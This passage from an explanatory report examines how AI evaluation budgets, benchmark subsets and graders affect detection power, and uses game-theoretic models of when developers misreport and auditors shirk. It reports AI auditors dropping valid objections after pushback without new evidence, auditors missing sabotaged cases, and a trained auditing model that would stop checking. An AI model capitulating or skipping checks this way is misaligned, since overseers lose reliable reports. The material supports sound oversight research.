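On HealthBench, an auditor could use the usual limit, about one six-hundredth of the larger one, and lose almost nothing. On FrontierMath, a tenfold cut would lower scores by nearly 12 points, although this estimate comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two oldest models stopped improving at a lower limit on FrontierMath than most of the newer ones, so a limit that was high enough for last year's models may be too low for this year's. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) says that a score at one budget is enough if a larger budget barely changes it. An auditor can check this by running a few tasks at a much higher limit.

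Extra attempts do not make up for weak elicitation, such as testing a system without a tool that real users will have. In an older FrontierMath comparison by Epoch AI, GPT-5 was run 32 times and solved only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs.

Better elicitation can cost less. Ghosh and colleagues cite a web-browsing test in which one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

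### Sixty-eight mathematics problems at $300 each

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős shows what an evaluation with a fixed budget finds and misses. Models have to prove or disprove problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were unsolved in August 2026. They write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

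GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000.

Astra solved the original two problems in all ten attempts, for between $47 and $271 per attempt. Its solutions to the other three cost between $363 and $1,384. Astra would therefore probably have solved the same two problems again if the $300 test had been repeated, but might have solved more with a higher limit. However, the extra attempts were not a controlled comparison, and Astra solved two of the three additional problems in only one attempt out of three.

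Whether the cheaper test was good enough depends on what the auditor had to show. The cheaper test would be enough to refute a claim that Astra could not solve any problem of this difficulty, and spending the other $200,000 would add little. But if the auditor had to list every problem Astra could solve, the cheaper test would miss at least three of the five.

An auditor should also count failed attempts. In these figures, no successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but the total cost was about $44,000 per problem solved. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten other mathematical problems and claimed that each cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

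Checking proofs in Lean saves a great deal of expert time. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) contrast it with a project that needed thirty referees for 39 written proofs and would need them again for every new system. A false proof is very unlikely to pass the Lean check, but the method misses real successes, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean. OpenAI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate models' mathematical ability.

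Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI, so the gap between 2 and 17 reflects other solvers and methods as well as the $300 limit. Still, anyone who had taken 3% as the most AI could solve would have been wrong within two months.

### Too few long tasks

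METR has too few long tasks to measure long time horizons precisely. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a skilled human 16 hours or more. As a result, the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. An interval that wide is consistent with a developer's claim of either a 10-hour or a 50-hour horizon. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

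More runs on the same five tasks would barely help. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the longest tasks followed the same pattern, with a 50% success rate on the mixed ones, six runs on each of five tasks would be equivalent to about 7 independent trials after the correction for related prompts. Doubling the runs to twelve per task would leave that figure at about 7, and halving them to three would lower it to about 6. Adding five more tasks, with six runs each, would raise it to about 14.

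An auditor who wants to know a model's average ability can therefore spend less on repeat runs and more on new tasks. Repeat runs matter more when the auditor wants to know whether a model can ever do something. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each, but together they solved eight different problems.

New long tasks are expensive because each human attempt at a 16-hour task takes at least two working days. Without such tasks, estimates of a model's time horizon depend more on how the analyst fits the data. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

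### Shortened benchmarks

Many questions in a large benchmark give much the same information about a model, so researchers have looked for small subsets that predict the full score. Ghosh and colleagues report that the ranking of models on one large language benchmark stayed nearly the same with 100 to 200 times less computing. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction they found was only 2 to 3.5 times.

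Even for ordinary question sets, small subsets can reliably rank only models whose scores are far apart. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared several ways of choosing questions, using results from hundreds of models. With 10 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, no method could rank models 3.5 points apart in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. Ranking closer models that consistently often took 250 questions, and at that size random selection worked about as well as the specialized methods.

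A random subset of questions can estimate a model's average score quite well, but an audit that uses one may miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 12 of the 12,032 questions, a random subset of 250 has only a 22% chance of including any of those 12.

Choosing questions by how earlier models performed can be worse than choosing at random. For agent tests, Ghosh and colleagues recommend a method that keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts completed. This ranks models efficiently, but it throws out every task that no earlier model could do. Those tasks matter most to an auditor who wants to know whether a new model has gained a dangerous ability.

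Predicting scores from other benchmarks has a similar weakness. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in a model's missing scores from a few known ones, but its method is unreliable for models unlike any in its data. The loss of accuracy may be small for new model families in general, since *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found only slightly larger errors when it predicted scores for families left out of the training data. These errors are for overall scores, so they are little evidence of how well the method would predict rare failures. An auditor could safely use such predictions to decide where to test first, but not to skip tests for dangerous behaviour.

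### Automated graders and auditors

Grading can be a large part of an evaluation's cost. For PaperBench, Ghosh and colleagues put the cost of an AI grader at $66 per paper with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with the larger o1. Using o3-mini saves over $15,000 across 20 papers, but it weakens the evaluation unless it detects nearly as many faults as o1.

An auditor can check a grader by planting known faults among the outputs and counting how many it catches, as with a positive control. Even checkers written for a single problem can fail. Adamczewski and Bloom report that another Epoch AI benchmark dropped two problems in July 2026 because the programs that checked them could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

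AI auditors can also find a problem and then let the audited party talk them out of it. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases, in which one AI model defended a decision and another judged whether the decision complied with a policy. The evidence always fell short of what the policy required. In 12% of cases, the auditor objected, received a reply that contained no new evidence, and then passed the decision. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%.

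This is a blogger's experiment on cases chosen to be difficult, so the rates may not apply to real audits. It also gives only weak evidence that the reply caused the errors. Auditors who heard no reply wrongly passed none of 25 cases, but a true error rate of 11% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

The blog suggests a rule that would cost almost nothing to apply. An auditor who has objected that a requirement lacks evidence may pass the decision only if the other side supplies that evidence, or if the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. The blog's author worries that this is too strict, since a new argument about old evidence can sometimes justify changing a verdict.

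## How does the chance of being caught change what an audited developer does?

A developer that knows its system breaks a requirement can fix the system, or report that it complies and hope the audit misses the violation. Its choice depends on the auditor's detection power, whether an audit takes place, and what the developer stands to gain or lose.

### When misreporting stops paying

Let *G* be the developer's gain from passing falsely, compared with what it would earn by complying. This could be the cost of a fix, or the extra profit from releasing a model three months sooner. If the auditor catches the developer, it loses *G* and also pays a penalty *F*, which may include lost customers as well as a fine. If *P* is the chance of being caught, misreporting earns on average

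(1 − *P*)*G* − *PF*.

Complying earns 0 on this scale, because *G* already measures the difference between the two. Misreporting therefore does not pay when

*P* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *F*).

For a gain of $10 million, the threshold is 20% if the penalty is $40 million and 50% if it is $10 million. The chance of being caught is the probability of an audit multiplied by detection power, so an auditor that examines fewer developers needs more power. The table shows the power needed for a gain of $10 million.

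| Penalty | All developers audited | Half audited | A quarter audited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million | 50% | 100% | impossible |
| $40 million | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| $90 million | 10% | 20% | 40% |

If auditors examine half of all developers and the penalty is only $10 million, they must catch every violation among those they examine to deter developers from breaking the rules. With no penalty, they must catch every violation even if they audit every developer. A company faces almost no penalty if it can silently leave an audit that is going badly, as companies could in METR's exercise of early 2026.

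Auditors also penalise some developers that comply. If a compliant developer pays *F* with probability *α*, complying costs it *αF* on average, and the threshold rises to

(*G* + *αF*)/(*G* + *F*).

For *α* = 10% and a penalty of $40 million, the threshold is 28% instead of 20%. A larger penalty helps less than before because it also makes complying riskier. The threshold stays above *α* however large the penalty is, so an audit can deter misreporting only if it penalises violators more often than compliant developers. In the sabotage experiment described earlier, auditors flagged 55% of sabotaged cases and 35% of benign ones. With those rates and the same gain and penalty, auditing every developer would be just enough to deter misreporting, but auditing half of them would not be enough.

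The cost of the report itself can matter too. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, include it in a model of AI agents that justify their proposals to one another. If an honest report costs *K* more to prepare than a false one, and the auditor makes no false alarms, the threshold becomes (*G* + *K*)/(*G* + *F*). An extra $5 million for honest documentation would raise it from 20% to 30%. (The inequality printed in the paper has the two reporting costs the wrong way round; this version follows from the payoffs that the paper gives.)

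### When the auditor decides whether to look

The deterrence condition takes the probability of an audit as given. But an auditor that pays for each inspection may inspect less when it expects to find less, and developers may anticipate this. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating such an opponent's actions as if they had a fixed probability, like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. Police, for example, have more reason to patrol when more drivers speed.

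In the inspection game, a developer decides whether to misreport and an auditor decides whether to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice. An inspection costs the auditor *c*, and catching a misreport earns it a reward *B*, such as a bonus or a better reputation. If the developer never misreports, the auditor saves money by not inspecting. Once the auditor stops inspecting, the developer gains by misreporting, which makes inspection worthwhile again.

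The only stable outcome, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, is a mixture. If a share *v* of developers misreports, an inspection earns the auditor *v* × power × *B* on average. The auditor is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when this equals *c*, so misreporting settles at

*v* = *c*/(power × *B*).

Developers are indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of being caught equals *G*/(*G* + *F*), so the auditor inspects a share *G*/[power × (*G* + *F*)] of them. The table assumes a gain (*G*) of $10 million and a reward for each catch of ten times the cost of an inspection.

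| | Developers that misreport | Developers inspected | Chance that a misreport is caught | Undetected misreports per 100 developers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Power 80%, penalty $40 million | 12.5% | 25% | 20% | 10 |
| Power 40%, penalty $40 million | 25% | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| Power 80%, penalty $90 million | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10% | 11 |

Halving detection power doubles misreporting, even though the auditor inspects twice as often. Raising the penalty halves the number of inspections but leaves misreporting unchanged, so slightly more misreports go undetected.

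This balance does not hold in two cases. If power × *B* is less than *c*, the auditor never inspects, and every developer that gains by misreporting does so. If power is below *G*/(*G* + *F*), even the certainty of being inspected would not deter anyone.

Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty can reduce violations at first, but argues that the police then notice the drop and cut back their patrols, so violations return to their old level. The same reasoning applies to rewards for good behaviour, which also change how often the police enforce the law rather than how often people break it. He also argues that both sides could reach the equilibrium without working it out in advance, by repeatedly switching to whatever had worked better for them.

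In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), an exchange among Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, Bianco objected to Tsebelis's conclusion about penalties. He argued that the police and the public meet repeatedly, so a game played once is the wrong model. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in an article also called *Crime and Punishment*, judged that the broader criticism of treating an opponent as unresponsive, like the weather, still held after the commentaries. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained his result about penalties again in two further models, one where each side lacks information about the other and one where the players have more strategies. He acknowledged that rival models led to different conclusions.

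Bianco's objection is especially strong for audits of leading AI developers, because there are few such developers and each needs a new audit whenever it releases a major model. If an auditor skips one inspection to save money, developers may expect it to do the same next time, so the auditor has a reason to inspect even when it expects to find nothing.

An auditor can get a similar benefit from commitment, or fixing and announcing its policy in advance. In the first row of the table, the auditor inspects 25% of developers, and 12.5% of developers misreport. If the auditor could bind itself to inspect slightly more than 25%, misreporting would no longer be profitable, and the model predicts that it would fall to zero. A higher penalty would then be useful, because at $90 million the auditor would have to inspect only slightly more than 12.5% of developers.

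An auditor whose announced inspection policy deters every violation never catches anyone. Each inspection then looks like a waste of money, and an auditor paid for the violations it finds would want to skip it. Developers would be more likely to believe the announcement if a law set the inspection rate, or if a contract paid for inspections regardless of what they find.

### Keeping bad systems from applying

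When certification is optional, a good test can also deter developers of bad systems from applying. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, models a regulator that announces its test and a company that then decides whether to pay for a trial, knowing whether its product is good.

If a bad system passes with probability *m* (the miss rate) and passing is worth *V*, its developer earns *mV* on average before the fee, and applies if this exceeds the fee. If passing is worth $100 million and the fee is $1 million, the miss rate must be below 1% to deter developers of bad systems. If passing is worth $1 billion, it must be below 0.1% at the same fee.

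An ordinary 5% error rate can therefore work for one product and fail for another. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average from the same trial, so it applies. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

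To deter companies from submitting drugs they know to be ineffective, regulators need much stricter tests for very profitable drugs than for average ones. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, calculates that for an average late-stage drug trial, a test could approve about 15% of ineffective drugs and still deter these submissions. Bates and colleagues assume a trial cost of $50 million and compare simplified versions of the US rules. When approval takes two successful trials, a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts, and submitting one loses money on average even if approval is worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, a placebo passes about 5% of the time, and the company would make $444 million on average for the same approval value.

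AI auditors probably cannot reach miss rates this low for the dangers that are hardest to detect. Auditors in the sabotage experiment missed 45% of sabotaged cases. At that miss rate, with $100 million at stake, the fee would have to exceed $45 million to keep bad systems away. A penalty for failing could do the same work. A developer with a bad system stays away when

*m* < (fee + *F*)/(*V* + *F*).

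With a $1 million fee, this requires a penalty of more than $80 million if the miss rate is 45%, and a little over $4 million if it is 5%.

A high fee can separate good systems from bad because good systems are more likely to pass. Suppose a certificate is worth $100 million and the audit's miss rate and false alarm rate are both 5%. A developer with a bad system would pay up to $5 million to be audited, while one with a good system would pay up to $95 million. Any fee between those amounts would attract only developers with good systems, but it would exclude a small developer whose good product was worth only $4 million.

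Bates and colleagues suggest that the regulator cap the profit a company can make, with a higher cap for stronger evidence that the product is good, and set the caps so that a bad product would earn no more on average than the trial costs. Suppose an audit costs $1 million. A developer might receive a licence to earn up to $50 million after a result that a bad system would achieve 1% of the time, and up to $5 million after a weaker result that it would achieve another 10% of the time. On average, a bad system would earn at most $0.5 million from each result, or $1 million in total, which only covers the cost of the audit. The betting test in which an auditor's stake does not grow on average if the system is sound uses the same principle, but here the developer makes the bet.

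If a bad system has a 5% chance of passing each time, five independent attempts give it a 23% chance of passing at least once. Whether this leads developers to submit more bad systems depends on who pays for the attempts. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that a regulator should make its tests stricter to allow for repeated attempts if the cost of the research is fixed, but not if the cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

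If a developer pays $1 million for each attempt at the $100 million certificate, a miss rate below 1% deters it even when it can retry, because each attempt costs more than its expected return. If $1 million buys five attempts, the miss rate on each must be below about 0.2% to deter it. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Five attempts with the same prompts would help the developer less, because the results would tend to agree. Trying five different auditors and publishing only the best report comes closer to five independent attempts.

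These models also assume that the company cannot tamper with the evidence. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, Ramdas (2026) constructs contracts that also reward a company for truthfully stating its product's average effect before the trial. But he assumes a verifiable experiment and describes strategic data manipulation as arguably impossible to handle. An AI developer that controls the auditor's access to a model may be able to influence the evidence. If it does, its system's chance of passing can be higher than the calculated miss rate.

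### Evidence from tax audits

The best experimental evidence that detection changes behaviour comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), a study of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

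Evasion was close to zero for income that employers, banks and other third parties reported directly to the tax authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. The earlier audits and the letters both raised self-reported income but did not change income that third parties had already reported. The tax rate, which determines how much a person gains by hiding income, had only a small effect on evasion.

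This fits the deterrence condition well. When the tax authority already has an employer's figure, false reporting is very likely to be caught, so there is little evasion for an audit to remove. Because the letters were sent at random, the result can't be explained by the authority having written to people who were already about to become more honest. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to third-party reporting may be a claim that an outsider's records could contradict, such as how much computing power it rented from a cloud provider.

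The experiment is weaker evidence of the size of the effect in AI audits. Its subjects were individual taxpayers, on whom the government could impose legal penalties, and a letter threatening an audit is a much larger change than raising detection power from 60% to 70%. The effect of an earlier audit may come partly from taxpayers learning the rules, which is a reason to give more weight to the results from the letters.

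There is some evidence that companies also behave better when they are more likely to be caught. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants cut their pollution after reforms made their auditors report more truthfully. The evidence for AI agents is thinner. Bańka and Chudziak had one AI model propose trades and another approve or reject them, sometimes after checking the first model's claims. Bad approvals were rare at every audit intensity tested, so the experiment gives little idea of how much a higher chance of being caught would reduce them.

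### Partial violations and the cost of complying

In the basic inspection game, a developer can only comply or misreport. In practice, a developer can often choose how far to break a requirement, which can affect how easy the violation is to detect. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a trained AI model. Deleting the data from storage is not enough, because the model has already learned from it. Removing the data's influence tends to make the model less accurate, so a developer has a reason to remove less of it than required.

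In the model, the developer chooses a number *ε* that limits how far the altered model can differ statistically from one that never saw the data. Complete removal means *ε* = 0, and larger values allow more of the data's influence to remain. If the auditor performs *m* independent inspections, its detection power is approximately

1 − e^(−*mε*).

This has the same form as the formula for finding a rare fault, except that the developer decides how visible the fault is. Four inspections would detect the remaining influence 33% of the time at *ε* = 0.1 and 86% at *ε* = 0.5.

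The auditor keeps the fine *p* and pays *c* for each inspection. If *ε* is below *c*/*p*, inspection costs more than it is likely to earn and the auditor does not inspect. Above that level, the most profitable number of inspections is (1/*ε*) ln(*pε*/*c*). With a fine of 20 times the cost of an inspection, the auditor would choose about 7.4 inspections at *ε* = 0.136 and catch 63% of violations. At *ε* = 1, it would choose only 3 inspections and catch 95%. (Fractions represent averages over many audits.)

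Lin and colleagues explain why an auditor might inspect less as people ask for more data to be deleted. Removing more data lowers accuracy more, so the developer removes it less thoroughly, and the violation becomes easier to find. When fines are high and there are many requests, the auditor can therefore inspect less and still catch more violations. They say this is consistent with recent changes in China, where new rules call for less frequent audits, and in some EU countries, which have increased audits. But China and the EU differ in many other ways, so the comparison only weakly supports their model.

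Higher fines improve compliance in this model, but in simulations the improvement levelled off once the fine was more than about twice the cost of an inspection. This is consistent with Tsebelis's result, which assumes that a higher penalty does not change what the auditor earns from a catch. Here the auditor collects the fine, so *B* rises with *F*. A larger *B* would also reduce violations in the simple inspection game.

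In the model, announcing the number of inspections in advance can also make compliance worse. The announcement always leaves the auditor better off by its own standards, which combine revenue with concern for compliance. But an auditor that cares mainly about revenue commits to fewer inspections than it would otherwise carry out, and the developer then removes data less thoroughly. An auditor that cares enough about compliance commits to more, so the announcement helps the people whose data is at stake only in that case.

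These results are more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size. Lin and colleagues assume that every inspection has the lowest miss rate their theory allows and that errors are independent across inspections. They calibrated the model on a small, 7,850-parameter classifier of handwritten digits.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds the cost of honest improvement. In its example, a loan applicant can raise a credit score by earning a qualification, which costs 0.6, or by faking a report of assets, which costs 0.2. Being caught costs another 2, including the loss of the loan. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40% detection, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the qualification instead.

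The applicant switches when the chance of detection reaches 20%. If the qualification cost 0.4 instead of 0.6, a 10% chance would be enough. An AI regulator could similarly reduce the detection power it needs by making compliance cheaper, for example by giving developers free tools for finding and fixing faults.

In this model, the applicant's behaviour depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught, so a 10% chance of losing 4 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 2. But the two are not equally good for honest applicants, because audits sometimes accuse them falsely. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner concerned with everyone's welfare prefers the reverse. They also find that auditing more than is needed to deter faking reduces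 welfare.

Unlike in the unlearning model, the chance of detection depends on which claim the applicant fakes, not on how much the applicant exaggerates it. An applicant who has decided to fake a claim therefore has no reason to keep the lie small. An audit that checks only whether a developer ran a required test could have the same weakness, because the developer would be as likely to be caught for leaving out one trial as for leaving out the whole test. In an audit that measures the rate of harmful answers, larger violations are easier to detect, as in the unlearning model.

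### When developers do not calculate like this

The deterrence condition says nothing directly about violations that the developer does not know about. The threat of an audit could still persuade it to look for them. If a system has a probability *v* of containing a violation, and the developer would fix anything it found, a complete search is worth

*v*[*P*(*G* + *F*) − *G*].

Searching for hidden faults has no financial value to a developer when the chance of being caught is exactly at the deterrence threshold. With a gain of $10 million and a penalty of $40 million, that threshold is 20%. If the chance of being caught is 40% and there is a 10% chance of a violation, a search is worth $1 million. Getting developers to look for hidden faults therefore takes more detection power than deterring deliberate misreporting. If the penalty is lower for honest mistakes, a developer may prefer not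 to look.

A developer's behavior depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. It may overestimate that chance because the auditor has a good reputation, or it may know from experience that the auditor's tests are weak. If an auditor's detection power increases but developers never hear about it, the auditor will catch more violations but won't deter any more.

Small and large companies may respond differently to the same odds. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) studies companies that dislike risk. In one standard version, a company values money by its logarithm, so losing half its wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. For the $1 million audit and $100 million certificate, a company with $2 million would apply with a bad system only if the miss rate were at least 15%. A company with $1 billion would apply at about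 1%, almost the same threshold as if it were indifferent to risk.

A small company may be unable to pay a large penalty. If it has only $5 million to lose, a $40 million penalty is effectively a $5 million one, and the chance of being caught needed to deter it from pursuing a $10 million gain rises from 20% to 67%. An audit fee paid in advance might deter such a company when the threat of a fine would not.

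The gain from misreporting can change as well. *A Fine Is a Price*, by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, points out that when punishment drives some people out of crime, the returns may rise for those who remain. Similarly, if an audit persuades most AI developers to delay a release until they have fixed a fault, a company that releases on time could face fewer competitors for longer.

Gneezy and Rustichini's main evidence goes against the deterrence condition more directly. When some of the Israeli day-care centres they studied introduced a small fine for collecting children late, more parents came late, and the number did not fall back after the centres removed the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, but treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A parent's obligation to a teacher is very different from a company's obligation to a regulator, but a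 developer's safety staff may also follow a rule because they believe in it. If a small fine became the only penalty for breaking that rule, their managers might find it easier to argue that the company should break it and pay.

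## Why might an evaluator choose a weaker test, and which payment rules prevent it?

An auditor's detection power affects what developers do, but the auditor decides how thoroughly to test. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for an audit, and a thorough test would cost the auditor $400,000 and a superficial one $100,000. If neither test would find a violation, the two reports would look much the same, and the auditor would keep $300,000 more by running the superficial test.

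### Why a weak test can be more profitable

Institutions often depend on monitors to enforce their rules, but Strulovici (2021) points out in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that monitors can themselves shirk, fabricate findings or take bribes, so someone has to monitor them too. An AI evaluator can shirk without doing anything plainly dishonest. It might set a low token limit, try only one scaffold or accept the developer's explanation of an odd result. Each choice is defensible, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the evaluator made it to save money.

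The auditor may also never be penalized for a miss, because the violation can take years to be discovered. Marinovic and Szydlowski cite the component that caused the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Problems with it had been known for nine years, and NASA had repeatedly shifted its own standards instead of censuring the contractor. They add that people who keep getting away with manipulation start to believe their monitors are ineffective, and so manipulate more. A weak AI audit could have the same effect on a developer that knows what the auditor missed.

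A developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer a weak one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, expect AI companies to pay more to evaluators they think will judge them favourably. They also allow that a company may pay extra for a prestigious evaluator if its users would otherwise trust a better-tested competitor. A company has this second incentive only if users can tell which evaluator is better.

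An evaluator that refuses the developer's money still isn't fully independent. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An unpaid evaluator that wants to test the next model therefore has a reason not to upset the developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that independent auditing can separate safety judgements from commercial incentives, but the separation is incomplete if the auditor needs the developer's goodwill for future work.

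### How much effort an auditor makes when someone checks its work

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models an auditor of company accounts that chooses how hard to work. Effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals detection power, so an auditor with an effort of 0.25 finds a quarter of bad cases. The total cost of effort is half the cost parameter multiplied by effort squared, so each equal increase in effort costs more than the one before. The auditor suffers a loss if it passes a bad case and a later check exposes the failure.

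The auditor works until a little more effort would cost as much as it saves in expected losses. This gives

effort = (probability of a bad case × auditor's loss from an exposed failure × probability that its work is verified) / cost parameter.

Suppose that 20% of cases are bad, an exposed failure costs the auditor $10 million, checks expose half of all failures, and the cost parameter is $4 million. Effort is then 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.25, and the auditor spends $125,000. If checks expose only 10% of failures, effort falls to 0.05 and spending to $5,000. The auditor's miss rate rises from 75% to 95%. (These numbers are invented, and the paper itself sets the probability of a bad case at one half.)

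Even if checks exposed every failure, this auditor would find only half of the bad cases. The formula also implies that the auditor makes less effort when violations are rarer. If 2% of cases were bad instead of 20%, the loss from an exposed failure would have to be ten times as large to produce the same effort. This is a problem for audits of rare but catastrophic AI risks, because a small evaluator could not pay a penalty that large.

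Gao and colleagues use the model to compare two ways of checking auditors. In peer review, other auditors use their expertise to decide how closely to check a report after seeing it. In public inspection, a regulator fixes the amount of checking in advance; their example is the PCAOB, the American regulator for auditors of listed companies. In the model, only the peer reviewer has private information, and only the inspector can commit to a level of checking.

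A checker that makes no commitment has little reason to examine a clean report, since most clean reports are correct. The auditor expects this and works less. The table shows the solution to the paper's equations when the auditor's loss is 0.8 times its cost parameter and the investors' loss from a bad project is 0.8 times the checker's.

| | Probability that a check exposes a failure | Auditor's detection power | Bad cases that neither finds |
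|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No commitment, no private information | 37% | 15% | 54% |
| Commitment, no private information | 48% | 19% | 42% |
| No commitment, perfect private information | 80% | 32% | 14% |

Commitment leads to more checking and more effort when the checker has no information of its own. Peer review does better once the reviewer's information is good enough. Gao and colleagues also find that commitment becomes more attractive relative to peer review when checks are expensive or when auditors respond strongly to penalties. Under peer review, a larger penalty for auditors leads reviewers to check less, because they expect the auditors' work to be better. In Tsebelis's model, police patrol less for much the same reason.

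Repeating an AI evaluation is expensive, and a clean report seldom reveals much about whether the evaluator missed something. In this model, both are reasons to set a programme of back-checks in advance. But the paper is a theory of financial auditing, and it assumes that auditors truthfully report what they find. Preventing an AI evaluator from softening its findings to please a client would require a different remedy.

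### Why bounties stop working

A government could instead pay auditors according to results. Bova and colleagues compare two ways of doing this when the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Under a bounty payment, an auditor receives money only for the violations it catches. Under a vigilant payment, it always receives the money, but loses it if the government learns that it missed a violation. (Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, the journal version of the paper, call bounties "adversarial incentives".)

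In the model, each auditor first chooses its quality. A high-quality auditor catches 60% of violations, and a low-quality one catches none but earns 1 unit more before any government payment. Developers see the auditor's quality before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. They can always comply, always violate, or comply only when they face a high-quality auditor. The table shows what an auditor earns when the government payment is 1.2.

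| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always comply | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always violate | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Comply only if the auditor is high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of 1.2 is too small even when every developer violates. The auditor catches 60% of them and earns 0.72 on average, which doesn't cover the extra cost of 1 for high quality. A bounty of 2 would bring in 1.2, making high quality worthwhile until developers notice that the auditor has improved and start to comply. The auditor then has nothing to catch and loses 1, so it goes back to low quality, and the developers go back to violating.

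A bounty of 100 would fail in the same way, because an auditor that deters every violation collects no bounties, however large. Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 developers that tended to copy their more successful peers. When competition pushed developers to take risks that were bad for society, auditors paid by bounty settled on low-quality audits and developers kept committing violations.

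Bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when developers comply and real violations are scarce. This would raise the false alarm rate and make compliance less attractive to developers.

Many technology companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws, through schemes called bug bounties. Bova et al. accept that these work well. The company offers the reward itself and usually faces no punishment when someone finds a flaw, so it has little reason to hide flaws. They expect the problems in their model to appear if a regulator began to penalise companies based on bug bounty results.

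The same difficulty arises when the auditor is an AI model in training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a pair of models, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. If *g* is the share of answers that are good, the auditing model's average gain from an audit is

reward for a catch − cost of an audit − *g* × (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

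With a reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and a false alarm cost of 2, the auditing model's gain from checking is 3 when half the answers are good, zero when 75% are good, and negative above that. Training would therefore push it to stop checking once the other model became fairly reliable.

Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards repeatedly during training. In programming tests with a small open model, this cut hallucinations by up to 52%. Governments would find this much harder to do because they can't renegotiate contracts with auditors that often.

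### Paying auditors unless they miss something

The vigilant payment works in the last row of the table, where developers comply only if the auditor is high-quality. A high-quality auditor then has no violations to miss, so it keeps the payment of 1.2, spends 1 and is left with 0.2. A low-quality auditor faces developers that violate, misses the violations and loses the payment. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of high quality, which is 1 here.

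If low-quality auditors catch some violations, they sometimes keep the payment, so it has to be larger. The condition in the paper is

payment > cost gap / (1 − low-quality detection rate²).

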